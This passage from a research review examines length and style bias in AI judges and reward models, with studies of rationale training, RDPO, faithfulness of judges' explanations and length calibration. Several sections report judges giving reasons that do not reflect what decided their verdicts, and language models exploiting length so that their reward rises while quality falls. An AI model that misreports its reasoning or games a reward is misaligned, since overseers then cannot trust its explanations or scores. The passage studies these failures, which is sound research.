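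Another of their tests suggests one way a generative judge could come to favor long answers. They made two versions of answers that were about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long, inserting false or harmful statements into one version and accurate or harmless statements in the same places in the other. GPT-4o generally became worse at identifying the faulty version as the answers got longer, and was especially likely to miss errors in the middle. Skywork-Reward v0.2, a scalar model, was less affected by length but detected errors best when they were near the end.

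The two versions are nearly the same length, so this test doesn't measure length bias. But a judge that misses more errors in long answers will tend to overrate those answers, even if it has no preference for length itself.

### Why higher accuracy is not evidence of less bias

Developers usually report that training on reasons raised a model's accuracy on a standard benchmark. Two scalar models on Llama 3.1 8B show how little this says about length bias:

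| Measure | Instruct-RM-RB2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form RewardBench | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| JudgeBiasBench length pairs before the rewrite | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| Correct verdicts reversed by length | 38.2% | 15.5% |

The two models are equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but Instruct-RM-RB2 is about two and a half times as sensitive to length, which a developer could not tell from the first two rows.

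A length bias can even raise a model's score on Long-form RewardBench, because the preferred answers average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741. In the question-answering part, the averages are 1,463 and 1,013. Huang and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't necessarily reflect a bias, because users who ask for long texts often want detail. Except for the mathematics questions, the labels come from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any length bias in those models can carry over into the labels.

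Generative judges have a real advantage on the mathematics questions, which have answers that can be checked. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%, while most scalar models scored around 70%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to step-by-step reasoning. The result is good evidence that writing out the reasoning helps a judge find mistakes in mathematics, but a judge that does this well can still prefer the longer of two correct answers.

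RM-Bench, with its balanced grid of styles, is a better test, but its average score still combines ability with bias. Zhou and colleagues trained a scalar model that scored eight points higher on RM-Bench than their generative judge, even though the scalar model was more sensitive to bias on JudgeBiasBench.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules. A generative judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and gets credit only if it chooses the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. A scalar model gives each answer the same score in either order and would get 50% by guessing. The two kinds of model therefore can't be compared directly by their scores on these benchmarks.

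Even among generative judges, a less biased judge can have a lower RM-Bench average. When Zhou and colleagues added debiasing data to the generative judge's training, its bias sensitivity rate fell from 20.7% to 10.8%, and its RM-Bench score fell slightly, from 61.8% to 59.3%. A developer who chose between the two judges by RM-Bench average would pick the one that is almost twice as sensitive to surface features. The gap between easy and hard pairs would be more informative, but Zhou and colleagues report only the average.

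## What rationales praise and how that changes answer length

The effect of training on rationales depends on which qualities they commonly praise. Two groups of researchers have counted these.

### Reasons from language models

In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 language models reply to 100 personal dilemmas, such as how to win back a friend after a quarrel. The same models then compared these replies with a reference model's, writing a short explanation before each verdict. Zhao and colleagues read 50 of the explanations and listed 38 reasons they gave, and GPT-4o matched 1,000 explanations to the list.

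The judges' most common reason for preferring a reply was that it was "more actionable". "More comprehensive" came second, "more detailed" third and "less verbose" ninth. The judges' instructions suggested five themes to consider, including actionability and verbosity but not detail or completeness, so they brought up detail unprompted and still mentioned it more often than verbosity.

The ranking may understate how often the judges praised brevity, because it splits that praise among overlapping entries. Explanations that called a reply "less verbose" often also called it "more succinct" (a correlation of 0.65). The same judges might praise detail less often in answers to factual questions than in answers to personal dilemmas, where someone may want several suggestions.

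This praise of detail doesn't prove length bias either. The models were limited to 250 words, Zhao and colleagues cut off anything longer, and 16 of the 20 models averaged between 207 and 236 words. A "more comprehensive" reply therefore usually fitted more into about the same space. Length clearly mattered only for models that wrote much less. The four lowest-ranked models all averaged under 200 words, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 115, while its predecessor came fourth with 228. In the published averages, length accounts for about 55% of the variation in the 20 models' scores, but only about 14% without the bottom four.

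Most preference data have no word limit. If judges use the words "comprehensive" and "detailed" as freely there, they will often apply them to answers much longer than the alternatives.

### Reasons from people

Zhao and colleagues also had 102 crowdworkers compare replies from nine of the models and tick their reasons on a form. The crowdworkers described the winning reply as clear 52.9% of the time and as concise only 15.9% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people and models both prefer longer replies that are clear, detailed and actionable. But the form had no box for detail or completeness, so the results can't show that people valued either one more than brevity.

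In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of answers to Reddit questions and explain their choices in their own words. They then analysed 50 of these justifications and 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system. For each justification, they noted which of nine aspects it mentioned and which of those decided the choice.

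Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were far more likely to choose based on conciseness, preferring short, direct answers even when these might be incomplete. They also more often chose based on whether an answer was specific. The most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy an answer was to understand.

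The crowdworkers did not use "complete" more than the experts did, which is evidence that the word is not just a careless reader's way of saying "long". Xu and colleagues suggest that noticing a gap in an answer takes knowledge of the subject, whereas anyone can see whether an answer is concise. An expert's praise of completeness is therefore more likely to refer to real content.

However, the evidence for this is weak. With 50 justifications from each group, chance could produce a difference as large as 12 versus 6. The experts and crowdworkers also judged different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention any aspect. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and crowdworkers in 20. That gap is too large to be chance, but the difference in length may explain part of it.

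### When thoroughness deserves the credit

Suppose a user asks how to reset a home router. A short answer says to hold down the reset button for ten seconds. A second answer adds that this will erase the Wi-Fi password and explains how to set a new one. A third instead adds a paragraph about the history of routers. A judge could call either longer answer "more thorough" than the short one, but only the warning about the password is useful to someone about to press the button.

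An answer deserves praise for thoroughness if it includes correct information that the user needs and the other answer lacks. A good rationale would name that information, for example "it warns that the reset erases the password". Padding the shorter answer can make it look "more thorough" without adding that warning.

Even an expert who names the extra material in a rationale can give that material too much credit. One expert hired by Xu and colleagues compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head. The expert preferred the one that gave both hormonal and environmental causes, because the other gave only one theory. But the expert also wrote that an inherited condition accounts for 95% of cases and that both answers had left out genetics. It is unclear how much the environmental cause added beyond making the list longer.

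In the earlier example about the date 30 days before 12 August 2021, the judge Con-J chose the longer answer, which repeated today's date from the question and then stated twice that 30 days earlier was 13 July. Con-J's rationale praised this answer for "a detailed reasoning process" and correct subtraction, although it contained neither, and faulted the short answer for lacking a detailed explanation.

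Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the rationale's correctness, and it scored 2 out of 5. The example shows that a correct verdict can come with a rationale that counts repetition as reasoning, and a model trained on such text would learn to credit repetition. It doesn't prove that a length bias caused an error, since 13 July is the right date.

Rationales sometimes use words like "depth" to praise the shorter answer. Asked to choose between two titles for a paper on rural revitalisation, Con-J preferred the one with more "depth of description", which was nine words long, while the other was eleven. Con-J's instructions may encourage such words, since they tell it to judge coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Judging coverage can lead it to comment on how much an answer includes, but the instructions don't prompt it to say what the answer should have left out.

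### How praise of detail could make answers longer

As in the earlier example of 100 pairs, training a reward model to predict rationales that include "more thorough" adds an incentive to detect length. A model that detects length won't necessarily reward it, but it can learn to do so when the labels tend to favor longer answers.

Length can affect the verdict more directly when a generative judge writes its reasons first. Once the judge has written that one answer is more comprehensive, choosing the other would contradict its own text. If training has taught the judge to often describe long answers this way, length will influence the verdict even when the judge could have found an error in the long answer.

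The bias can then grow through repeated training. The language model learns to write the answers that the judge prefers, so its answers get longer. Developers collect new comparisons from these answers, and the judges who explain them again praise the most detailed ones. If each round made answers 20% longer, their length would roughly double in four rounds. This can happen even when every label is correct and every reason is honest, as long as annotators mention useful additions more often than useless ones.

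Rationales can also discourage length, because one that faults an answer for repetition or irrelevant material gives the reward model evidence against length that a label alone does not. So rationales could make answers longer or shorter, depending on which faults they point out.

### Adding rationales to direct preference optimisation

Just and colleagues measured the effect of rationales on answer length. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model's own probabilities supply the reward:

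r(answer) = β · log [ P(answer | prompt) / P₀(answer | prompt) ]

P is the probability the model now assigns to the answer, P₀ is the probability it assigned before preference training, and β is a scaling constant. Their method, rationale-DPO (RDPO), adds the rationale term described earlier to the preference loss.

They set γ, the weight of the rationale term, to 2 in their main experiments. They mainly trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used the same model to write the rationales. They gave it the preference label and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better.

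Just and colleagues took preference pairs from two public datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback, using 12,000 pairs from each for training and 512 for testing. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers alone, then applied either DPO or RDPO. The table shows average lengths. Just and colleagues report the dataset lengths in characters. They give no unit for the model's answers, but their printed examples suggest those lengths are also in characters.

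| Dataset | Preferred answers in the data | Rejected answers in the data | Model's answers after DPO | Model's answers after RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

With rationales, answers to the Orca prompts were less than a fifth as long, and answers to the UltraFeedback prompts were 37% shorter. Just and colleagues conclude that rationales make the model less susceptible to verbosity bias.

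Some of the printed answers support this. One prompt quotes a narrator who has decided to live in Finland for a semester and wonders about falling in love there, then asks where the narrator will be in a few months. The DPO model says Finland but adds many paragraphs on how to maintain a long-distance relationship. The RDPO model says Finland and adds one sentence about how falling in love might change the plan. Another prompt asks for a tweet expressing a single sentiment. The DPO model writes tweets for all the sentiments, while the RDPO model writes only the one requested.

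The RDPO model doesn't shorten every answer. When a prompt asked for a newspaper article about two cricketers, its article was about as long as the DPO model's. Both articles contain made-up details, such as the players' ages. The DPO model gave Jack Tector's age as 23 and Nathan Smith's as 21, and the RDPO model gave the same two ages the other way round.

### Was there a length bias to reduce?

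In the Orca data, the preferred answers are shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a reward model that learned to rely on length would favor short answers. Yet after DPO, the language model wrote answers more than twice as long as either kind. The preference labels can't easily explain this, so the cause is more likely DPO itself. Just and colleagues cite earlier work by Ryan Park and others on DPO's tendency to exploit length. The drop from 2,021 to 364 characters therefore corrects a fault in how DPO trains a language model, and it is weak evidence about whether rationales stop a reward model from learning to favor longer answers.

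The RDPO model's answers may also have become too short. At 364 characters, they were less than half as long as the preferred answers in the data (784 characters). If the preferred length is about right for these prompts, many of the model's answers could be leaving out something useful. A removal test would show whether the model had learned to avoid padding or simply to be brief.

UltraFeedback provides better evidence for the reading that Just and colleagues favor. Its preferred answers are 16% longer than its rejected ones, so a model could learn that longer answers are preferred. The DPO model's answers were far longer than the preferred answers, and its win rate fell with more training data, which Just and colleagues attribute to overfitting and exploiting length. The model trained with rationales wrote answers averaging 1,299 characters, almost the same as the preferred answers' 1,305,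 as one would expect if the rationales had stopped it from exaggerating the length difference between preferred and rejected answers.

All the printed sample rationales come from Orca, so it is unclear what the UltraFeedback rationales praised. Because the preferred answers in UltraFeedback tend to be longer, the model explaining why they won may often have praised their detail. If it did, the shorter answers after RDPO are evidence that training on praise of detail doesn't make a model verbose. If the rationales mostly praised clarity or concision, the result shows only that a model can learn brevity from text that recommends it.

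### Did the rationales teach brevity?

There are good reasons to think that the rationales for Orca favored short answers. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter if the rationales mention conciseness. Many of their general rationales praise it, and the three they print all fault the rejected answer for excess: one for an unnecessary explanation, one for unnecessary details, and one for going "into excessive detail".

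The length of the rationales may matter as well as their content. The three printed rationales are about 310 to 440 characters long, close to the RDPO model's average answer length of 364. In DPO the same model learns to write both the answers and the rationales, so practice at writing short rationales could by itself shorten its answers.

This practice could have a strong effect because the rationale term is so large. At the start of training, both answers have a reward of zero, so the preference term is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose a rationale has 80 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7. Its negative log probability is then about 28.5, and multiplying by the γ of 2 gives 57, more than 80 times the preference term. A term's size doesn't determine exactly how much it changes the model, but most of this loss measures how well the model writes rationales.

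A scalar reward model doesn't write the answers it scores, so learning to write short rationales couldn't shorten those answers directly. This is another reason to do further tests before applying the result to reward models.

Just and colleagues also trained models on faulty rationales, including general rationales with their meaning reversed. The model trained on the original rationales beat the model trained on the reversed ones in 87% of comparisons and lost in 10%. This fits the idea that the model learned brevity from the original rationales, because reversing "unnecessary details" turns a criticism of length into praise. But the reversal also made the rationales wrong about everything else, and Just and colleagues don't report how long the resulting answers were.

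The same is true of the model trained on shuffled rationales. It lost almost every comparison, which suggests that its answers were bad in ways unrelated to length. Their length would still be useful to know, because if they were also short, then practice at writing rationales shortens answers even when the rationales are unrelated to the pair. If the reversed rationales made answers longer than the original ones did, the content of the rationales would be at least partly responsible.

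### A judge that asked for concise answers

The main evidence that RDPO improved answers, and didn't just shorten them, is its win rate against other models. On Orca, the DPO model needed about 9,000 training pairs to win about 60% of its comparisons with the model that had been through only the first stage of fine-tuning. RDPO reached the same rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually exceeded 66%. The RDPO model also beat the DPO model more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

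However, the judge in these comparisons, GPT-4o, was asked which answer was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". On Orca, the DPO model's answers were more than five times as long as the RDPO model's, so the concision criterion gave the RDPO model a large advantage. The win rates therefore can't show how much of its lead came from better content.

The size of that advantage is also uncertain. When Just and colleagues tested different values of γ, the model trained on general rationales with a γ of 2 had a win rate of 57% over the DPO model on Orca. In their experiments with longer training, the win rate after one pass through the data was 76%. They don't explain this 19-point difference, which is far larger than their stated margin of error of less than three points.

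Just and colleagues ran another test with a different judge and no request for concision. They trained two language models on the Orca pairs and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. RDPO again had higher win rates than DPO. For each language model, the average answer lengths of the original, DPO and RDPO versions were within 9% of one another, so differences in length can explain little of the improvement.

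This is the best evidence that the rationales improved something other than brevity. But it also shows that the large drop in answer length on Orca did not carry over to AlpacaEval. Many Orca prompts ask for something brief, such as a fact from a passage, so wordy answers can be shortened most there. On AlpacaEval, DPO had not made the models wordy.

Just and colleagues suggest that shorter answers may also contain fewer false statements. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the RDPO models gave the expected answer more often than the DPO models, at 35.7% against 34.9% after training on Orca and 33.1% against 31.5% after training on UltraFeedback. These differences are small, and TriviaQA tests one-line facts, so it doesn't measure false statements in long answers.

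### Opposite reasons for the same preference

The samples also show that a model may praise detail or brevity depending on how it is asked to explain. Just and colleagues generated two kinds of rationale for each Orca pair. They asked the model for high-level reasons in the general rationale, and to be specific and as detailed as possible in the detailed one.

In one pair, the question was which organs secrete hormones that help keep the body's internal conditions stable. The general rationale says the preferred answer directly names the kidneys, while the rejected one is too detailed. The detailed rationale says the preferred answer gives "a clear and detailed explanation" of the hormones, while the rejected one doesn't say which hormones the kidneys secrete or what they do.

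Both rationales explain why the same answer won, but one criticizes the rejected answer for too much detail and the other for too little, so they can't both be right. The model was given the winning answer and seems to have produced a plausible reason without checking it against the text. Asking for a detailed rationale may also have led the model to praise detail.

Whenever a language model writes rationales from known labels, developers could make those rationales favor brevity or thoroughness by changing a sentence in the instructions, perhaps without noticing. Counting how often the rationales praise each would reveal this preference, but checking whether the praise is true also requires reading the answers.

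Just and colleagues trained separate models on general and detailed rationales, which comes close to testing what the praise does. On Zephyr-7B-Beta, a third language model, general rationales gave a win rate of 55% to 58% over DPO, while detailed ones gave 48% to 51%. Neither kind was consistently better on the two Mistral models. Just and colleagues suggest that better rationales matter more for Zephyr. The detailed rationales could also have lowered the win rate by making answers longer, since the judge favored concise ones. However, the paper reports no answer lengths for this comparison either, and the two kinds of rationale also differ in length and specificity.

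### Changing only what the rationales praise

A cleaner experiment would use rationales that are equally true, specific and long, and differ only in whether they praise detail or brevity. This is hard with ordinary preference pairs. If the preferred answer is longer because it contains more useful material, a rationale that praises its brevity is false.

Experimenters could solve this by building pairs in which both kinds of praise are true. Suppose a user asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and two equally long answers both cover light, water and drainage. The better one also says to pinch off the flowers, while the worse one adds that basil is popular in Italian cooking. A rationale praising detail could be "It is more complete because it also says to pinch off the flowers." A rationale praising brevity could be "It is more focused because it leaves out the remark about Italian cooking."

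The experimenters would build several thousand such pairs on different subjects and train three copies of the same scalar reward model: one on labels alone, one on labels and rationales that praise detail, and one on labels and rationales that praise brevity. The rationales would be an extra training target, and the models wouldn't write or read them when scoring. Each rationale would name the particular fact or remark, since a model could learn to predict generic praise without using the content of the answers. Because the better and worse answers are equally long, the labels wouldn't teach any preference about length. If the two models trained on rationales treated length differently, the rationales must have caused the difference.

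After training, each model would score 1,000 new answers with and without an added irrelevant sentence, and 1,000 with and without one of their useful facts. If praise of detail reinforces verbosity, the model trained on such praise should prefer the padded versions more often than the label-only model does. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 2.2 percentage points, so a five-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance in the choice of test pairs. Training each model several times would show whether the gap also exceeds the variation between training runs.

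The model trained on praise of brevity should prefer padding less often, but it also has to pass the second test. If it no longer penalizes answers for omitting a useful fact, it has learned a bias against length itself. If the model trained on praise of detail penalizes missing facts without rewarding irrelevant sentences, then praise of thoroughness is harmless as long as the rationale specifies the extra detail.

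Repeating the experiment with generative judges would show whether writing the reason before the verdict makes the effect stronger. The experimenters could then use each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers to ordinary requests and compare the lengths of the chosen answers. That would show whether a preference learned from a few thousand artificial pairs is strong enough to change the answers users see.

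## Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

If a judge writes that one answer contains a calculation error, this is evidence that length didn't sway the verdict only if the verdict depended on that error. The judge may instead have chosen the longer answer because of its length before writing a plausible reason for the choice. In that case, training could improve the rationales without making the verdicts less biased.

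Asking a model for its reason first doesn't guarantee that the reason drives the verdict. The model has processed both answers before it starts writing, and it may already lean toward one. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites earlier work by Turpin and colleagues in which language models relied on hidden cues to answer questions but didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

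### Con-J's reasons and verdicts drift apart

Ye and colleagues compared five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of good and bad judgments. GPT-4o rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with the verdict. Versions trained on more pairs gave more accurate verdicts and more correct rationales, but their rationales were less consistent with their verdicts.

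Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because the preference labels supervise only the verdict, so Con-J improved faster at picking the winner than at explaining the choice. They sorted its training judgments by verdict alone, which fits this explanation.

In one of the paper's mathematics examples, soldiers are building a 2,000-meter line. They average 350 meters a day for three days and have two days left, so they need to build (2,000 − 1,050) / 2 = 475 meters a day. Answer 1 gets the subtraction wrong and arrives at 700, while Answer 2 gives 475. Con-J correctly chose Answer 2, but its rationale calls Answer 1 "straightforward and accurate", credits Answer 2 with a slightly simpler expression and a correct result, and never mentions the calculation error. GPT-4o gave this rationale 2 out of 5 for correctness and 1 out of 3 for consistency.

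That rationale doesn't indicate which answer won, so something else must have decided the verdict. Con-J may have detected the error without mentioning it, which would be harmless. But on another pair of answers, length could influence the verdict without being mentioned.

Ye and colleagues dropped the questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the dataset's label, so the trend in the ratings covers only questions that GPT-4o could judge. A high consistency score also proves little about whether the reasons drove the verdict, since reasons written to justify a verdict already reached would agree with it too. A low score is more informative, because a verdict can't follow from an explanation that doesn't support it.

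In another test, Ye and colleagues gave rationales from a well-trained Con-J to the untrained model it started from. These made the untrained model's verdicts more accurate, by about as much as rationales from GPT-4o did. So a rationale can change a verdict, at least when another model wrote it. But most rationales make it obvious which answer they favor, and the untrained model may have just adopted that choice. A sharper test would replace a judge's own rationale with one supporting the other answer, then count how often the verdict changes to match, since a verdict that rarely changes was already settled before the rationale.

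### Explanations that adapt to padding and confidence

Tapwal and colleagues changed things that should not affect a judge's choice and measured how both the verdict and the explanation changed. In most of their tests, the judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, both written by the same language model, so neither was clearly better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

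The judges were five open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They were following a prompt, and Tapwal and colleagues did not train them on rationales, so the results bear on written reasons in general and only indirectly on rationale supervision. Each judge worked under three prompting conditions:

- The baseline asks for a verdict with an explanation of two to four sentences.
- Structured chain of thought (SCoT) tells the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
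- Proof-Before-Preference (PBP) has the judge write notes on those four criteria, with quotations or references as evidence. It can't change the notes afterwards, and it must score the summaries from the notes alone before it ranks them.

Some tests varied the labels on the summaries. Blind showed no labels, Truth marked one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older extraction program, Flip swapped those labels, and Placebo added a credible but meaningless badge. Reveal-After showed the swapped labels and then corrected them. After the correction, judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts in the baseline condition and 76% to 82% with SCoT, but only 5% to 22% with PBP. The summaries had not changed, so the judges could evidently explain opposite verdicts on the same texts.

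It is less clear that the judges were following the labels. In the baseline condition, the Gemma judge chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 unlabeled pairs and in all 1,000 when the label credited that summary to a language model. With the labels swapped, it still chose summary 1 in 800 pairs. Showing any label seems to have pushed it toward summary 1.

The tests closest to length and style bias changed the summaries themselves. Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary, or made its tone more assertive without altering the facts. They used four measures:

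- Label-anchoring in outcomes (LAO), or outcome anchoring, is the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes toward the altered summary.
- Label-directed shift (LDS) is the size of that movement, in percentage points of all verdicts.
- Explanation drift is how far the explanation moves from the original one when the verdict stays the same, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Cue alignment is the share of explanations whose language matches the change, for example by treating padding as detail or an assertive tone as precision.

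Suppose a judge picks each summary in 10 of 100 comparisons and calls the other 80 ties. After one summary is padded, the judge picks it 20 times, picks the other 10 times, and calls 70 ties. All the movement is toward the padded summary, so LAO is 1 and LDS is 10 points. LAO would still be 1 if only one verdict had moved, so it means little without LDS.

| Change to one summary | Condition | Outcome anchoring (LAO) | Shift (LDS) | Explanation drift | Cue alignment |
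|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | PBP | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 points | 0.08–0.11 | 15–26% |
| Padding | Baseline | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 points | 0.14–0.18 | 30–55% |
| Padding | SCoT | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 points | 0.22–0.28 | 48–70% |
| Confident tone | PBP | 0.00–0.15 | 0–2 points | 0.08–0.11 | 18–26% |
| Confident tone | Baseline | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 points | 0.13–0.18 | 48–67% |
| Confident tone | SCoT | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 points | 0.22–0.28 | 50–70% |

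SCoT made the judges most susceptible to both changes. Step-by-step analysis didn't help in Soumik's padding test either. But the SCoT result may not test reasoning before the verdict, because Tapwal and colleagues describe SCoT as requiring notes and scores first, while the prompt they print asks for a verdict followed by an explanation.

PBP did best, perhaps because a judge that has to cite evidence can't easily present repetition as detail. But it also called 82% to 94% of the unaltered pairs ties, and a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will resist padding regardless of what it bases its verdicts on. Ties were the right verdict for most of these pairs, so a test that removes important content from one summary is needed to show whether PBP still detects the difference.

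The explanations changed more than the verdicts did. With SCoT, padding moved at most 14 verdicts in 100, yet about half or more of the explanations used language that matched it. So when a rationale praises detail, length did not necessarily decide the verdict. (Some drift is also legitimate here, since an honest explanation can mention that a summary has become repetitive.)

I would not rely on the exact values, which come without confidence intervals. The baseline judges never declared a tie on the unpadded pairs, so an anchoring score between 0 and 1 is possible only if padding made them declare some ties, which is odd. In the label tests, explanation drift was 0.75 to 0.81, which on this scale means a cosine similarity below −0.5. That would suggest that two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts had nearly opposite meanings.

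There is some evidence that length can affect a judge's score through the analysis the judge writes. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, had a language model rate mathematics problems that they assumed to be flawless. Longer problems tended to get longer written analyses, and longer analyses tended to come with lower ratings for correctness and higher ratings for fit to the task. Once they held analysis length constant, problem length was no longer significantly related to either rating. This evidence is only correlational, and the model was rating exam problems instead of choosing between answers.

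### Using explanations to find biases

Even an unfaithful explanation can contain clues about the verdict. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses judges' explanations to look for biases not listed in advance.

The BiasScope method starts with seven known biases. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each comparison to display one of them. The judge under study then gives a verdict and an explanation. BiasScope keeps the cases that the judge gets wrong and prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning further. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.

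To check a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set, JudgeBench, to include the feature the judge may favor. If the judge then makes more errors than it did on the original answers, BiasScope adds the bias to its list and starts another round. It accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text exactly.

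The acceptance rule is lenient because it counts any increase in errors. If rewriting only changed verdicts at random, about half of the useless candidates would pass. It is also unclear how much the explanations contribute. Asking for the further explanation raised the number of accepted biases from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another, but the teacher had the judge's original explanations even without it. A teacher given only the answers and the wrong verdicts might have found many of the same biases.

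Length is a particular problem, because the rewritten answers were often longer. Lai, Ou and colleagues therefore cut them back to roughly their original length and tested two judges again:

| Worse answers | Llama judge's error rate | Mistral judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten to display various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same rewrites, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |

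The paper concludes that length is not the main cause, since some of the increase remains after the answers are cut short. But cutting them removed 86% of the increase for the Llama judge and 93% for the Mistral judge. These figures probably overstate the role of length, because cutting also deletes some of the biased text and can leave an answer unfinished. Still, some biases with names like "novelty" may work largely through length, even if the judge's explanation never mentions it.

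Explanations can therefore suggest what to test. If a judge's explanations often give "depth" as a reason for preferring an answer, a developer can pad some answers and see whether the verdicts change. The developer has to run the same test even if the explanations never mention length, because the omission is no evidence that length has no effect.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

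If supervising only the verdict lets a judge's reasons drift, developers can supervise the reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does this with human comments from HelpSteer3. GPT-5 splits each comment into separate reasons and drops generic ones that don't point to evidence. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another language model matches them one to one with the human reasons.

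The judge's reasons score higher when the ones that match the human's come early in its list. Suppose the human gave two reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. The judge's reward is that score if its verdict is right and zero if it is wrong.

Here is how the reasons changed under each kind of training:

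| Training | Human reasons matched, HelpSteer3 | Human reasons matched, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone also produced more reasons that concerned only format, length or tone. Supervising the reasons as well kept such reasons about as common as they had been before training.

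That result covers only what judges write, and a judge can learn to stop mentioning style while style still affects its choices. Rewarding reasons that resemble human ones encourages this. Verdicts on RM-Bench, the grid of styles, are better evidence. Supervising the reasons raised the average from 83.6% to 86.7% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 84.9% to 87.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. On the chat questions, the larger judge improved from 68.7% to 74.9%. These gains are encouraging, but RM-Bench averages reflect both a judge's ability and its style bias.

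The same researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judge learned to write good reasons but gave verdicts inconsistent with them.

In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues also supervise both, using reference explanations. Their matching instructions rule out vague claims such as "A is more detailed than B", which should discourage generic praise of length. However, Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the references after seeing which answer had won. It was instructed to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting if it found no material difference, so some references may give a style reason for a choice that had another cause.

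Lai and colleagues then used their judges to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 59.7 with the smaller R-Align judge, against 57.6 with a judge of the same size trained on verdicts alone. With the larger judges, the scores were 61.7 and 59.4. But these runs can't show whether R-Align reduces length bias, because they all used a length penalty that would have hidden much of any difference in how strongly the judges favored long answers. An answer automatically received the lowest reward if it exceeded the reference answer's length by more than a set margin, which ranged from 40% to 60% depending on the length of the reference.

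Their results suggest that a judge's reasons can reveal differences that its accuracy doesn't show. Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But the reasons failed to match the reference in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. The two judges also differ in other ways, so the mismatched reasons may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

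### Whether unfaithful reasons can still help

Training on explanations may reduce bias even if the stated reasons don't faithfully describe the verdict. It may teach a model to notice errors, and the model can use that ability later whatever it writes. Tao and Shokri's results with image classifiers support this. After training on explanations, the classifiers relied less on a planted shortcut, even though they gave no explanations at test time. Con-J also resisted planted biases better with reasons than without them, although its reasons did not always match its verdicts.

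This reply is sound as far as training goes. A scalar reward model that learns from rationales but outputs only a number gives no reasons that could misrepresent how it reached its score. But accepting the reply means giving up one of the main attractions of generative judges, that people can check their reasoning. If the benefit doesn't depend on the stated reasons, reading them can't confirm it, and developers have to measure the verdicts on padded and shortened answers.

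The reply also assumes that the verdict will use what the model learned from the explanations. This can fail, as it did for the judge rewarded only for its reasons. Rewarding the reasons and the verdict together helps, but if the longer answer usually wins in the training data, a judge can still earn most of that reward by describing the content correctly and then choosing by length. That strategy loses reward only on pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

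Making the reasons faithful does not remove a bias. If a judge mistakes repetition for thoroughness and chooses the longer answer because it seems more thorough, an explanation that gives this reason is faithful, but the verdict is still biased. Faithful reasons would make such a bias easier to find, but correcting it would still require training the judge to tell repetition from useful detail.

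## Rationales compared with direct corrections for length and style

Developers can also correct a reward model's preference for length or style directly, without written rationales. They can subtract the effect of length from the scores, train the model on comparisons in which the worse answer looks better, or change the model's internal signals while it scores answers. If one of these methods works as well as rationales and costs less, developers have little reason to collect rationales for this purpose.

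### Subtracting the effect of length

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct the scores of an already trained reward model. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on the answer's length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. They then subtract the line's prediction from the answer's score.

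Suppose a long answer scores 5.0 and a short one 3.9. Answers of similar length average 4.2 and 2.5, respectively. Subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0.8 and 1.4, so the short answer now ranks higher.

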